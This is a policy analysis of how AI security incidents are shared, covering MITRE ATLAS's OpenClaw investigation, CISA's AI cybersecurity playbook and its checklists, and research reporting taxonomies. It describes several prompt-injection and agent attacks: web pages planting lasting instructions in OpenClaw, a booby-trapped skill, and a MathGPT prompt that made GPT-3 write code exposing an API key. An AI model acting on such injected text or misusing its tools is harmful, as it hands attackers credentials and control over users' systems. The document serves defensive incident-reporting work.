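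Cunningham and Dotter mention neither the confidential exchange nor the verifiable vulnerability reports, so their post is evidently not a full account of the plan. Its omission of the exchange therefore doesn't show that MITRE dropped it, and other MITRE documents from 2026 still direct people there. In its impact report, the Center asks for participants in the "AI Incident sharing platform". In a February report on the AI agent OpenClaw, published three months before the results came out, MITRE asks readers to send in ongoing incidents through the site.

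It is less clear whether MITRE was still developing the exchange. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense set out six lines of work for 2026, one of which includes ATLAS, but did not mention incident sharing in any of them. Based on the public evidence, MITRE may regard the site as a finished service that no longer needs a research project, or it may have lost interest.

The organizations behind the second phase were larger and more conventional than those in 2024. Cunningham and Dotter thank sixteen organizations, including five banks, up from three, and four security companies, down from five.

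The Center's impact report instead counts 17 members, including all ten of its "research partners", the top tier of membership. The seventeenth was probably Bank of America, the only research partner on the Center's advisory council that Cunningham and Dotter don't thank. It may have left early, or they may have forgotten to thank it.

Of the 2024 participants that no longer appear, FS-ISAC is the most significant loss for incident sharing, because it could have passed warnings to financial firms too small to join MITRE's Center. The departure of HiddenLayer and Cato Networks matters less because both have continued to supply material for ATLAS through their published research, with two case studies each since November 2025.

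### The first Rapid Response Report

Of the initiative's results, what Cunningham and Dotter call the first ATLAS Rapid Response Report comes closest to the promise of faster sharing. They don't identify it further, but it is almost certainly the OpenClaw investigation that MITRE (2026) published on 9 February. MITRE called it the first in a series, and Sundar (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, thanked the Secure AI project lead for contributing.

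OpenClaw, earlier called ClawdBot, is an open-source AI assistant that people run on their own devices. It answers them through their usual chat apps and can carry out tasks without asking for approval at each step. To do this it needs passwords and access to files, so an attacker who takes control of the assistant gets both. MITRE examined four cases:

- **25 January 2026.** The security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly finds hundreds of OpenClaw control panels exposed on the internet. Through them he reaches credentials for Anthropic, Telegram and Slack, and in at least one instance gains full control of the container, the walled-off environment the assistant runs in.
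- **26 January.** O'Reilly publishes a booby-trapped "skill", an add-on that OpenClaw users can download. It runs a harmless command on their machines to warn them of the danger.
- **1 February.** The company DepthFirst shows that a single click on a malicious link can give an attacker control of the user's machine.
- **3 February.** HiddenLayer shows that a web page can plant lasting instructions in OpenClaw, so that an attacker can go on sending it commands.

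MITRE's introduction calls these "critical incidents", but ATLAS classifies all four as exercises by researchers, most of whom were trying to warn users before a criminal did the same. For the second case, MITRE's report mentions over 4,000 downloads of the skill in an hour, while the ATLAS case study counts 16 users who downloaded and ran it in the first eight hours. The larger number seems to come from O'Reilly showing that he could exploit the download system to make a skill look popular, so 16 is the better measure of how many people the skill reached.

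MITRE's analysts mapped each attack to ATLAS techniques and drew them on one graph, which makes the report more useful than four separate blog posts because it shows what the attacks have in common. Prompt injection, misuse of the agent's tools and changes to its configuration kept recurring. A company that can't fix everything can start with these, for example by blocking the agent from using its tools in response to text from an untrusted web page, or by requiring a person to approve any deletion.

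The report came out so quickly that it lists the mitigations for three techniques as "Still Under Investigation": malicious links, changes to the agent's configuration, and escape from the container to the host machine. Those are the main steps of DepthFirst's one-click attack, so readers got a good description of the attack before MITRE could recommend a way to stop it.

Still, MITRE was fast by its own standards. It published 15 days after O'Reilly's first finding and six days after HiddenLayer's, whereas the cases in the table above took between five weeks and almost three years to reach ATLAS. This was partly because O'Reilly, DepthFirst and HiddenLayer had already published their findings under their own names, so MITRE didn't have to persuade anyone to come forward, agree terms with their lawyers or work out which details would identify them. With a confidential report from the hospital,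 MITRE would have to do all of that first, so we can infer little from the OpenClaw investigation about how quickly the exchange would share a warning.

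## How CISA's AI playbook works

### The exercises of 2024

CISA developed the playbook around two tabletop exercises in 2024. The June exercise in Reston took participants through an attack on an AI-enabled system, in three modules. According to CyberScoop's *CISA leads first tabletop exercise for AI cybersecurity*, they tried to decide what makes an incident AI-related, what information they would need from one another, and how companies and the government should work together. Fifteen companies took part, and cyber agencies from Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand observed.

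The results were modest but useful. Clayton Romans, JCDC's associate director, said in Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) that CISA learned whom to contact at the companies after an AI incident, and the companies learned whom to contact in the government. He told CyberScoop that JCDC also had to agree on shared terms with AI companies that were new to this kind of work. If a security analyst uses "incident" to mean a break-in and a model developer uses it for any bad output, they can waste hours during an attack.

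Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI developers, hosted the other exercise in San Francisco in September. It simulated an AI security incident in financial services, and CISA brought in infrastructure operators to try out a draft of the playbook. Including operators made sense because a bank that buys a model may be the first to notice an attack on it but the least able to inspect it. In CISA's launch announcement, Jen Easterly, then the agency's director, said about 150 specialists took part across both exercises. A little over 50 had come to Reston, so the San Francisco exercise was probably about twice as large.

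CISA credits the exercises with refining the playbook but does not list the revisions, so it is hard to tell what the exercises changed in the text. One visible change is the title. In June 2024 CISA promised an "AI Security Incident Collaboration Playbook", and Omar Santos of Cisco still used that name in his endorsement on launch day. The final title drops "Incident" and replaces "Security" with "Cybersecurity". The new title fits the contents better, because the playbook covers only cybersecurity and CISA uses it to ask companies to share information well before anything goes wrong.

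In *Thoughts*, a blog post on a JCDC.AI exercise, the AI security practitioner josephtlucas praised how CISA ran the exercise but considered "information sharing" too broad a problem to solve. The Department of Justice and the Department of Defense have different missions and powers, and a large group may include a company's customers, suppliers and competitors. A company might gladly tell some of them about an attack but strongly object to others finding out. josephtlucas also suspected that companies already have enough channels and hold back because the risks of sharing seem to outweigh the benefits. The playbook partly addresses these risks by letting a company limit how widely each report is shared, but no Traffic Light Protocol color allows sharing with the Department of Defense while excluding the Department of Justice.

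### The companies and agencies behind it

The playbook lists 21 companies as partners, and CISA and the press named 13 of them at the launch. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI develop AI models. Amazon Web Services, IBM and NVIDIA supply much of the computing power for such models and also build their own. Cisco, HiddenLayer, Palo Alto Networks and Protect AI sell security products, and Scale AI supplies data. CyberScoop's *CISA’s AI cyber collaboration playbook aims to spur information-sharing* names the FBI and the National Security Agency's Artificial Intelligence Security Center among the government contributors. Australian and British agencies also contributed.

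CISA had the big AI developers that MITRE's Secure AI project lacked. But none of the 13 companies named at the playbook's launch is a bank or a hospital company, and MITRE's project had both. CISA did hear from users of AI, because some infrastructure operators tested the draft in San Francisco, but the named companies are mostly developers and security vendors. Contributing to the playbook doesn't commit a company to reporting anything through it.

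### What counts as an AI cybersecurity incident

The playbook defines an AI cybersecurity incident as an event that, without lawful authority, endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system, any other system it enables or creates, or the information on any of these systems.

CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook Fact Sheet* (2025) invites reports of attempted attacks, scanning and activity that is merely suspicious. The hospital's near miss would therefore count, even though the stranger's job never ran.

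The words "without lawful authority" exclude people who have permission, so if the hospital pays a firm to break into its system, the break-in is not an incident under this definition. The hospital could still report what the firm found as a vulnerability. MITRE, by contrast, accepts such exercises.

Security engineers traditionally protect a system's confidentiality, integrity and availability. An attacker can violate an AI system's confidentiality by copying the model or reading users' conversations, its integrity by altering the training data or the model's instructions, and its availability by overloading the system so that people can't use it.

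The broadest part of the definition covers systems that AI "enables or creates." After the Reston exercise, Romans similarly told CyberScoop that an incident could threaten the AI system itself or another system that an AI had created. A hospital's appointment service that relies on a language model is clearly enabled by AI. But programmers now write much ordinary software with AI assistants, and read literally, the definition would make every break-in to that software an AI cybersecurity incident. CISA presumably doesn't want all of those reports labeled as AI, but the definition provides no way to separate them.

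The definition covers an attack that uses AI only if the target is an AI system or depends on one. A criminal who gets a chatbot to write phishing emails does not endanger the chatbot, so using it is not enough to make the attack count. For the same reason, the definition is hard to apply to an AI agent that breaks into another company's ordinary servers, as the agent breaches of 2026 showed.

### What CISA leaves out, and three test cases

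CISA excludes AI safety, fairness and ethics from the playbook. In the fact sheet, it gives risks to human life, health, property or the environment as examples of what is out of scope, and tells organizations to deal with them promptly under their own procedures.

The sensible reading is that an organization should report the intrusion through the playbook and handle any physical danger by other means. CISA exists to protect power grids and hospitals, where nearly any serious attack on an AI system would threaten life or property, so the playbook can't exclude an attack just because it might hurt someone.

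Suppose an intruder poisons the hospital's X-ray software by altering its training data so that it overlooks certain tumors. The tampering belongs in a report to CISA because it violates the system's integrity without lawful authority. The missed tumors are a risk to health, so the hospital has to find the affected patients through its own procedures. If a technician had mislabeled the same scans by mistake, the patients would be in just as much danger, but without an intrusion there would be nothing to report under the playbook.

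A hospital whose software starts missing tumors may not know at first whether the model was sabotaged or is simply bad. CISA accepts unconfirmed suspicions, so the hospital can report before it finishes investigating, but only if someone there thinks of sabotage. Staff who assume the model is bad will send the problem to the software supplier or a medical regulator, and a real attack could go unreported to CISA for months.

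A stolen API key is an easier case. An API key is a string of characters that lets a program use an online service, here an AI model, and charges the use to the owner's account. A thief with the hospital's key may be able to read files stored with the service or use up the hospital's allowance, so that its own requests fail. Either would bring the theft within the definition. If the thief only runs up a bill, it's doubtful that the theft meets the definition, because the model still works as its developer intended. The hospital should still report it, because it can't be sure what else the thief has done, and another organization may have lost a key in the same way.

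If a chatbot that nobody has tampered with tells a patient to take a dangerous dose of a medicine, the playbook doesn't cover the incident, because no one endangered the system without authority and the harm is to the patient's health. MITRE would accept a report of it as an accident, but a company that knew only about CISA's playbook could reasonably conclude that it had nowhere to report the incident.

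The definition is hardest to apply when someone talks a chatbot into misbehaving. If a visitor uses a cleverly worded message to extract another patient's records, the breach of confidentiality clearly counts as an incident. If the visitor gets the chatbot to explain how to make a poison, the system has lost no data and the visitor has used a chat window open to everyone. One could argue that the message violated the chatbot's integrity by overriding its instructions. CISA asks for reports to include the hostile prompt and the chatbot's answer, so it evidently expects some attacks of this kind, but the definition doesn't specify how far the visitor must go for an attack to count.

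CISA doesn't explain why it limited the scope this way. The narrow scope is defensible because CISA is a cybersecurity agency with no special knowledge of medical dosing, and the legal protections for sharing apply only to certain cyber threat information. But it means an organization has to diagnose a failure before it knows where to report it.

### Where to send a report

A JCDC partner would normally send its information to JCDC by email, and CISA encourages partners to follow a checklist. Organizations that aren't partners can write to the same address.

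CISA also has a web form for voluntarily reporting incidents through an encrypted channel. Because the form is used for every kind of cyber incident, a partner that submits it should also email its JCDC contact, so that the people who work with AI companies know the report concerns them.

Newly discovered vulnerabilities go through CISA's coordinated vulnerability disclosure process, in which the person who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately and gives it time to prepare a fix before anyone publishes the details. CISA asks people reporting flaws to use this process for any proof of concept (a working demonstration of how to exploit a flaw) that isn't widely known, because these are too sensitive for the ordinary checklist. This precaution is reasonable, since a leaked demonstration would give attackers a finished tool. Partners can use the checklist for flaws that attackers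 are already exploiting or demonstrations that are already public.

One event may therefore need two reports. If the hospital had found the stranger's job in 2023, it could have emailed JCDC about the intruder and reported Ray's missing permission check through the vulnerability process. But the second report would probably have stalled, because Ray's maintainer denied there was a flaw.

### Sharing before an incident

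CISA wants partners to share information routinely as well as after an attack. The fact sheet lists four kinds of information: malicious activity, trends, forthcoming publications, and assessments. Axios' *Feds debut new plan for reporting AI security threats* (2025) adds that the playbook explains how to report suspicious behavior and pass on newly public reports about attackers.

Unpublished reports are probably the most valuable of these. Security firms often spend weeks preparing an account of an attack, and criminals read it the same day as everyone else. If a firm like Oligo Security, which exposed the ShadowRay break-ins, showed CISA its draft, the agency could look for exposed machines and warn their owners before publication. The firm would still get credit for its discovery and would give up very little. A hospital that reports its own break-in risks much more, so security vendors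 will probably share more of this information than victims will.

Public reports can be worth sending to CISA, even though it can read the news itself, because a partner may notice that a published attack resembles something in its own logs.

### The two checklists

Checklist 1 covers the terms on which a partner shares information. The partner tells CISA whether it wants feedback, marks the information with a TLP color, and says whether the sharing should be unattributed. These choices take little effort, and the partner should make them before it sends anything, because if it asks for confidentiality later, it can't be sure who has already read its report.

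CISA still knows who sent an unattributed report, so it can ask the sender for details if another partner needs them, such as which version of a model the intruder attacked.

Checklist 2 covers the incident or vulnerability itself. The version in CISA's fact sheet has almost sixty items in nine groups and handles both ongoing attacks and new vulnerabilities, although Axios described the playbook as having a separate checklist for each.

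| Group | Examples of what CISA asks for |
|---|---|
| Description | Whether it is an attack, an attempt, a scan or a vulnerability; whether the information is first-hand; how certain it is |
| Detection | How the intruder got in, how someone noticed, network addresses, times |
| System and network vulnerabilities | Known flaws under attack, and flaws that worry the partner even without evidence of an attack |
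| AI artifacts and systems | The model's name, version, task and source; its developer; any agents or outside platforms in use |
| Users or victims | Industry, location, data lost, severity of harm, number of people affected |
| Broader impacts | Spread to other systems, effects on suppliers, critical infrastructure or the federal government |
| Mitigations | What the organization has done, such as restoring an earlier version of a model |
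| Attribution | Who the attacker may be, and which techniques and tools they used |
| Technical analysis | The hostile prompt and the model's response, overlap with older malware, traces left behind |

Nobody could complete the whole checklist on the day of an attack, and CISA welcomes partial reports. It also asks how confident the reporter is, which matters because partners are supposed to share early, when they may have little more than a hunch. Still, the length is a drawback for anyone without a security team. A hospital administrator, for example, may see questions about command-and-control infrastructure (the machines an attacker uses to direct malware) and decide that the playbook is meant for somebody else. The administrator would be partly right, because CISA and its partners designed it for security analysts, incident responders and other technical staff, according to Axios.

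The AI-specific items are the best reason for a separate checklist. An ordinary incident form has no place for the prompt that made a model misbehave, or for the outside systems the model could reach directly. Listing those systems is especially useful when a company has connected a model to its email and files, because the list shows how far an attacker could have gone. CISA also asks which techniques the attacker used, if possible in the terms of MITRE's ATLAS and ATT&CK catalogs, so that analysts can compare reports from different companies more easily.

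Many of the checklist's other items would suit any computer break-in, such as those about changed file extensions, odd behavior in the registry (where Windows stores its settings) and overlap with old malware. josephtlucas wondered whether AI security incidents really differ from traditional ones, and thought existing ways of sharing information could probably handle AI incidents too. The checklist gives that view some support, since it reads as a conventional form with a good set of AI questions added. That is roughly what was needed for the Ray break-ins, where the intruders mostly stole passwords and computing power.

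One item in the playbook asks for "model information about the training dataset" but then lists properties of the model, such as its architecture and version. An organization with poisoned data would have to describe the data elsewhere, perhaps under supply chain effects, where CISA mentions data provenance. CISA's examples of harm are "financial" and "reputational". They don't include injury, which a hospital would care about most, and this is consistent with the playbook's exclusion of safety.

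As with MITRE's form, detailed answers make the reporter easier to identify, so the hospital may want to leave out some details or give the report a stricter TLP color.

### What CISA does with a report

Partners send reports to what CyberScoop calls a central hub. CISA's staff sort the reports, combine them with other information, check whether they are sound, and analyze them. They remove victims' identities and add context from other sources. CISA then decides whether to take defensive action and what to share.

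CISA might compare the hospital's report with reports from two universities and find that all three had seen the stranger's network address in the same week. Validation would include ruling out an innocent explanation, such as a researcher scanning the internet for exposed clusters. An analyst would delete the hospital's name. During enrichment, an analyst might connect the address to a group that had previously mined cryptocurrency on other people's machines. A bank would learn more from the resulting warning than from the hospital's email, because no single victim could have known about the others.

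CISA can also draw on what it sees on federal networks and on what the FBI and foreign partners know. In arguing for the playbook, Easterly told Axios that no single organization has all the information needed to manage AI risks.

CISA may share the result with companies, other federal agencies, state and local governments, and foreign partners, as far as its TLP color allows. If a hospital marks its whole report TLP:RED, CISA can share almost none of it.

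CISA doesn't treat these steps as a fixed sequence. Its diagram shows triage, analysis, enrichment and publication, with side routes for further collaboration and for exchanges between analysts, some used only as needed. A serious report could therefore lead to calls to other companies while someone is still checking the details. The fact sheet gives no times for the steps. The design dates from January 2025, before JCDC lost more than 100 contractors when a contract lapsed that July, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

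### Enhanced coordination

When a report requires more than a warning, the playbook provides for enhanced coordination, in which CISA and several partners work together on a threat, often at the same time. The fact sheet sets no threshold for this, such as a number of victims or a level of damage. CISA's staff assess what partners have shared and choose their response as the situation develops.

We can guess from Checklist 2 what would matter most to CISA. It asks whether attackers are already exploiting a flaw, whether the flaw affects critical infrastructure or the federal government, and which other products might expose their users to it. CISA would find it hard to put off a report of attackers exploiting a flaw that affects critical infrastructure or the federal government and involves a widely used product. One failed attempt on one hospital would probably lead to no more than a note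 to other partners.

CISA lists eight kinds of action, which it can take separately or together. They fall roughly into three groups:

- **Warning people.** CISA can share information that helps others detect or prevent the attack, publish intelligence reports, and find and notify victims who don't know that they are victims.
- **Acting against the attacker.** CISA and its partners can expose the attacker's methods, disrupt the machines behind the attack, and agree on how to deal with malicious infrastructure.
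- **Helping defenders.** CISA can share detection tools, offer its services before an attack, and reassess a threat as it changes.

Notifying victims would have been the most useful of these actions against the Ray campaign, because a direct message from CISA could have reached operators who did not belong to a sharing group and had missed the public warnings.

Organizations also need to work together when no single one can stop an attack. An intruder might steal a key from a hospital, use it to access one company's model, and send the stolen data to another company's server. The hospital can cancel the key, the model's developer can search for the same behavior in other accounts, and the server's owner can shut it down. If they act days apart, the intruder has time to move. The Reston exercise prepared for this by making sure that each side had the other's contact details.

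### No duties, no deadlines

The playbook imposes no duty to report. CISA says the playbook does not create policies, impose requirements, mandate actions or override existing legal obligations. For example, if a law requires a hospital to disclose a leak of patient records, emailing JCDC doesn't replace that disclosure.

The playbook sets no deadlines, though CISA urges partners to share "early and often". CISA also doesn't promise feedback, so a company might submit a report and never learn whether anyone used it. Partners can ask for feedback in Checklist 1, and the launch announcement describes actions that CISA "may" take.

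The missing promise to follow up with companies that report is the most damaging of these gaps, and it would be the easiest to fix. A company takes a risk when it reports, and the clearest reason to report again is that its last report helped someone. CISA could promise to acknowledge each report and, a month later, to send a sentence on what became of it, even if it couldn't promise a full analysis of every email.

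CISA describes the playbook as voluntary in its launch documents but doesn't argue that it should be. People who helped create it came closest to giving a reason when they told Axios that it grew out of three and a half years of building trust, which made companies and agencies feel safer about sharing confidential information with one another. Eric Wenger of Cisco said the exercises had let companies look officials "in the eye" and see that they would use the information as expected. CISA also keeps JCDC separate from federal contracting, so a company's decision to join or stay out doesn't affect whether it gets government work.

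Voluntary sharing can produce more detailed reports. A company required to report will often have its lawyers write the shortest account the law allows, while one that trusts the recipient may send its logs and discuss the incident by phone. The playbook couldn't have made reporting mandatory anyway, since agency guidance can't create new legal duties. But trust takes years to build and depends on people meeting, and most organizations that use AI have never met anyone from JCDC.

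Alex Levinson, Scale AI's head of security, told Axios that his company would keep sharing intelligence with its JCDC partners even if the new administration dismantled the program. This suggests that those relationships are strong, but also that companies like his would share without a playbook. A hospital needs a playbook more, but a voluntary one gives it instructions without the relationships that made those companies willing to follow them.

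## What a shared report contains

The playbook includes a completed checklist, so even an organization with no contacts at CISA can see what a finished report looks like. CISA based it on a January 2023 attack on MathGPT, an application that answered math questions, by rewriting a public ATLAS case study as a report from the application's developer. Two shorter examples, about the facial recognition company Clearview AI and the software library PyTorch, also retell public cases. CISA had a good reason to use public cases, since printing a partner's confidential report would have broken the playbook's promise of confidentiality. The examples therefore illustrate how to write a report but are not evidence that any company has sent one in confidence.

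### How the attack on MathGPT worked

MathGPT sent its users' questions to GPT-3, a language model made by OpenAI. GPT-3 was bad at exact arithmetic. According to PromptRiskDB's *Achieving Code Execution in MathGPT via Prompt Injection*, which reproduces the ATLAS record, such models do better when asked to write code that solves the problem. MathGPT therefore had GPT-3 turn each question into a small program, ran the program, and displayed the answer.

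This design gave every visitor indirect control over what the server ran. Someone who typed an instruction instead of a math question could get GPT-3 to write a program for another purpose, and MathGPT would run that program too. The attacker tried several wordings until one worked. One program read out the application's API key, which a thief could have used to run GPT-3 at the owner's expense until the budget ran out. Another program never finished running, and the application stopped working.

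The attacker is unknown in CISA's version but was actually Ludwig-Ferdinand Stumpp, whom PromptRiskDB names in a record labeled as an exercise. CISA's change is realistic, because a developer who finds strange instructions in the logs can't tell whether they came from a thief or a curious researcher. The change probably doesn't affect whether the event counts as an incident, because CISA's definition depends on whether the person had lawful authority, and good intentions don't give someone that authority.

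The attack became public almost immediately. On 3 February, Willison (2023) quoted a post, almost certainly by Stumpp, about reading out the key of "a very well known GPT-3 application". The post did not name the application, but its two sentences gave other developers most of what they needed to know, including the cause: if an application directly executes part of what the model returns, a malicious user can run practically any code.

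### The completed checklist

The table follows the groups in CISA's checklist. It sets the facts of the MathGPT case beside what another operator could do with them.

| Part of the report | The MathGPT case | Use to another operator |
|---|---|---|
| Description | An actual attack, reported by the application's developer | Give it more weight than a rumor or a theoretical flaw |
| Detection | The attacker got in through the box where users type questions | Search its own logs for instructions that aren't questions |
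| AI system | GPT-3 wrote code, and the application ran it | Find out whether any of its own applications do the same |
| Effects | An exposed key and a stopped service | Keep keys where the model's code can't read them, and limit how long a program may run |
| Attribution | Unknown attacker | Very little |
| Technical analysis | A sequence of steps that match ATLAS techniques | Compare the sequence with earlier attacks on its own systems |

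The AI system entry is the most useful because it describes a design that many developers might have chosen independently. The attacker's identity matters much less to them, since a developer who stops running untrusted code is safer regardless of who attacks. Identity would matter to the FBI, or to CISA if the same person had attacked ten companies.

A reporter can mark a field "Unknown/Not Willing to Share". This lets the reporter skip a question without explaining why, but it combines two answers that a recipient would treat differently. Suppose the hospital used the label when asked how many patients an attack affected. If the hospital doesn't know, CISA could offer to help it find out. If it knows but won't disclose the number, CISA should ask whether a stricter Traffic Light Protocol color would change its mind. CISA can phone the hospital to learn which answer it meant, but a bank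 that receives the warning without the hospital's name can't. CISA could fix this by splitting the label in two, although some companies would then choose "unknown" for anything their lawyers didn't want to disclose.

CISA's completed example also omits an important remedy, rotating the API key, which means canceling the old key and issuing a new one. AVID (2023), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, records that the response to the attack included this step. Without this step, a copied key keeps working even after the developer fixes the application.

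AVID's entry lists MathGPT as the deployer and leaves the developer blank, which shows how easily people can confuse the two roles. OpenAI developed the model, and someone else developed the application around it. A report should identify both because they can respond to the attack differently. OpenAI could cancel the key or look for unusual use of it, but only the application's developer could stop the server from running whatever GPT-3 wrote.

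Other operators had the same problem. NVIDIA was one of several parties that independently found a similar flaw in optional components of LangChain, a popular library for building applications on language models. An attacker could use the flaw to run code remotely. Somebody reported it publicly to LangChain on 30 January 2023, and two more reports followed in February. NVIDIA requested a CVE number at the end of March because the flaw was severe and LangChain had no immediate remedy. For about two months, a company that relied on the CVE list would have found nothing about the flaw. PromptRiskDB's record of the MathGPT case still links to no CVE entry. A report like the one in the playbook could have prompted a company to search its own code for the same design without waiting for a CVE number, although Stumpp's post could have done so too.

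josephtlucas suggested that people planning to share information should begin by working out what each party lacks. For MathGPT, other developers lacked a description of the dangerous design, OpenAI lacked the fact that somebody had stolen a particular key, and CISA lacked a way to tell whether this was one attack or many. No reader needed the whole checklist. CISA could therefore mark next to each group of questions who is likely to use the answer, which would help a reporter with an hour to spare decide where to spend it.

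The example does little to prepare a company for confidential sharing. CISA marked it TLP:GREEN, and the fictional developer agrees to be named. MathGPT's developer had nothing left to keep confidential by then, but a company that did would want to see the other options in use. CISA could have added a second version, marked TLP:AMBER and unattributed, with a note on which details it had removed. Readers could have compared the two and judged whether the shorter one was still useful.

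### Clearview AI and PyTorch

Clearview AI sells police a tool that searches for a face among photographs collected from the internet. In 2020 a security researcher found that the company's private code repository required a password but allowed anyone to register an account. The repository contained the source code, access tokens for the company's Slack workspace, and the keys to cloud storage that held about 70,000 videos. According to ATLAS, an intruder with access to training data could make the system misidentify people. The researcher didn't do this, and there is no evidence that anyone else did.

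As in the Ray break-ins, hardly any of the useful information in the Clearview case is about AI. Recipients need to know that the registration page was open and which keys were in the repository, so they can check their own pages and repositories. The most important entry is the list of what an intruder could have reached, even if no intruder came. The case is also much harder to disguise than the MathGPT one. Few companies sell facial recognition to the police, so readers would almost certainly recognize Clearview even if the report left out its name.

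The attack on PyTorch, a free library widely used to build AI models, happened in the supply chain. PyTorch's nightly builds (daily test versions) depended on a smaller package called torchtriton. In December 2022 somebody uploaded a malicious package with the same name to the public index of Python software. The installer gave the public index priority, so people who installed the Linux nightly build between 25 and 30 December got the malicious package. It collected information from their machines, including files that can hold passwords and keys, and sent it to the attacker's server.

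Unlike the other two cases, this one gives recipients facts they can check mechanically: a package name, a range of dates, and an address to which infected machines sent data. Without needing to understand any AI model, a company could search all its computers in an afternoon, remove the package, and replace any key that an infected machine held.

CISA's example maps the steps of the attack but omits who would tell whom and when, which matters most in a five-day attack over Christmas. Suppose the hospital had noticed strange traffic from one machine on 27 December. It could have told CISA, the PyTorch team, or the people who run the package index. The index could have removed the package to stop new infections, the PyTorch team could have warned its users, and CISA could have contacted infrastructure operators that follow neither the index nor the PyTorch team. The hospital should have told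 the index first, because each hour of delay meant more infected machines. The example should have included a short timetable showing when the hospital calls the index and emails CISA, and what it tells each of them before it is sure.

### Two research proposals for AI reports

Researchers have also tried to work out what such a report should contain. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, 2024) revises the group's earlier taxonomy, published as *Position*. The group includes employees of Microsoft, IBM and Palo Alto Networks, companies that are all partners in CISA's playbook. In mid-2024 the group held twelve calls with experts in fields such as AI security and governance, asked what each would want in a reporting scheme, and compared the answers with existing databases and research. In late 2025 the taxonomy became the basis for a planned standard at ETSI,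 a European standards body.

Bieringer and colleagues separate the vulnerability from the incident. One vulnerability can lead to many incidents, and one incident can involve several vulnerabilities. In the Ray campaign, one record could have described the missing permission check, and each victim could have cited it and added only what happened on its own machines. CISA's checklist covers both in one form, so in principle every victim would describe the flaw again.

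The taxonomy has 30 fields, about half the number of items on CISA's checklist, but some are more detailed. A reporter gives the origin of the system's data, model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and code. Other fields cover the system's intended use, any different use at the time of the attack, who had access to each component, and which defenses the attacker got around.

Bieringer and colleagues define an incident more narrowly than CISA does. The event must affect an AI system's confidentiality, integrity or availability and also lead to harm, such as injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of certain legal rights, or damage to property. The hospital's near miss would not qualify, though the hospital could still record the vulnerability. Even the MathGPT case might not qualify, because it is unclear whether a leaked key and a few hours without the service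 amount to damage to property. CISA also accepts reports of attempted and suspected incidents, which is better for an early-warning system.

Bieringer and colleagues' tests of their taxonomy are encouraging but small. Three of the researchers used it to describe five incidents from existing databases. They measured agreement with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of tags two people both chose by the number that either chose. If two people share four tags and each adds a different fifth, the index is 4/6, or about 0.67. The researchers' average was 0.71. ChatGPT's agreement with them was only around 0.55, so they recommend it only as an aid. The people tested had helped to design the taxonomy, and they worked from incidents that others had already written up. The tests therefore don't show whether a hospital administrator would fill in the fields the same way during an attack.

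*Establishing Minimum Elements for Effective Vulnerability Management in AI Software* (Fazelnia, Moshtari and Mirakhorli, 2024) proposes fifteen elements for a public database of AI vulnerabilities, including the root cause, the affected products, how an attacker could exploit the flaw, and how to mitigate it. Because the list was designed for vulnerabilities, it has no fields for the details of an incident, such as how many patients lost their records at a hospital or how the hospital responded. It has fields for the vendor and for whoever first reported the flaw. Both are normal in a public database, where researchers want credit, but a confidential exchange would have to make the reporter's name optional or remove it.

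One of the fifteen elements is a severity score. Fazelnia and colleagues argue that the usual scoring system doesn't capture the ways AI systems change or make worse decisions, and acknowledge that nobody can yet measure this reliably. Their worked example, an attack that reveals whether somebody's data was used to train a model, still gets 9.0 out of 10. An operator should treat the score as a judgment and read the explanation beside it.

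### Fields that are missing or hard to fill

The three schemes treat some of the most useful information quite differently.

| Information | CISA's checklist | Bieringer and colleagues | Fazelnia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended purpose | The model's task | Intended use, and actual use if different | In a separate bill of materials |
| Supply chain | The model's source and developer, effects on suppliers | Origin of data, weights and code | The vendor, with dependencies in the bill of materials |
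| Existing defenses | Mainly steps the organization took in response | Measures in place, how the attacker got around them, fail-safes | Recommended mitigations |
| Agent permissions | Agents and outside platforms in use | Who had access to the model and data, with agents left for later | The privileges an attacker would need |
| Logs | The hostile prompt, the model's response, traces of the attack | No separate field | No separate field |

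A system's intended purpose is easy to state and lets a recipient judge how serious a flaw is. MathGPT's purpose also explains why it ran code. A chatbot that only recommends recipes doesn't need to run code, so its developer could remove that ability.

The supply chain is harder to report because the organization that suffers the attack often doesn't know it. MathGPT's developer could say that the application used GPT-3, but only OpenAI knew exactly what data GPT-3 was trained on. The hospital may have bought its X-ray software from a company that adapted a model from a public repository, and may not know that the repository exists. If the hospital left the field blank and marked it as unknown rather than withheld, CISA would know to ask the supplier.

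Details of existing defenses are probably the most valuable information that companies will refuse to share. If a hospital reports that an attacker got past a particular filter, the filter maker's other customers learn that it isn't enough. But a plaintiff's lawyer could use the same report to show that the hospital relied on a weak product, and another attacker could learn which filter to look for. According to an opinion piece in CyberScoop, after the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline many companies worried that sharing incident details with federal agencies would bring regulatory consequences or expose data. Describing defenses raises those concerns more directly than giving the attacker's address.

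Permissions matter most for an AI agent, a system that uses tools to carry out tasks. The hospital's appointment assistant might be able to read the calendar, send emails and open patient records. CISA asks which agents and outside platforms a partner uses, but that list doesn't show what the assistant could do in each system. An assistant that can read a record can leak it, and one that can also edit the record could change a patient's medication. A report should therefore give, for each tool, what the agent could read, what it could change, and which actions needed a person's approval. Bieringer and colleagues don't cover agents yet, but in early 2026 they were collecting feedback from another 20 experts to add them.

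An agent's logs, if somebody kept them, would show how it used those permissions. They may also contain patients' conversations or the passwords the attacker was looking for, so the hospital shouldn't send them whole. A dozen timestamped lines in order, showing the text that misled the agent and the actions it then took, would let another operator search for the same pattern. Preparing those lines takes longer than ticking a box and requires someone who can tell which lines matter.

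### How much to ask for

Experts who saw early versions of the taxonomy told Bieringer and colleagues, who developed it, that it was bureaucratic and covered things a reporter wouldn't know or a company wouldn't want to share. The researchers replied that reporters may leave out any field or stay anonymous. This is the right policy for a voluntary exchange, but if every field is optional, the most sensitive ones will usually be empty. Bieringer and colleagues acknowledge that which fields should be mandatory is still an open question.

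Much of the work of reporting is describing the system, which a company can do before anything goes wrong. Bieringer and colleagues suggest importing the details from a model card, a standard description that developers publish with a model. Fazelnia and colleagues propose an AI bill of materials that lists a model's data, dependencies and permitted uses, among other things. Some entries, such as the carbon footprint, would be useless after an attack, but a hospital that kept the document up to date could attach it to a report and spend the first day writing about the attacker.

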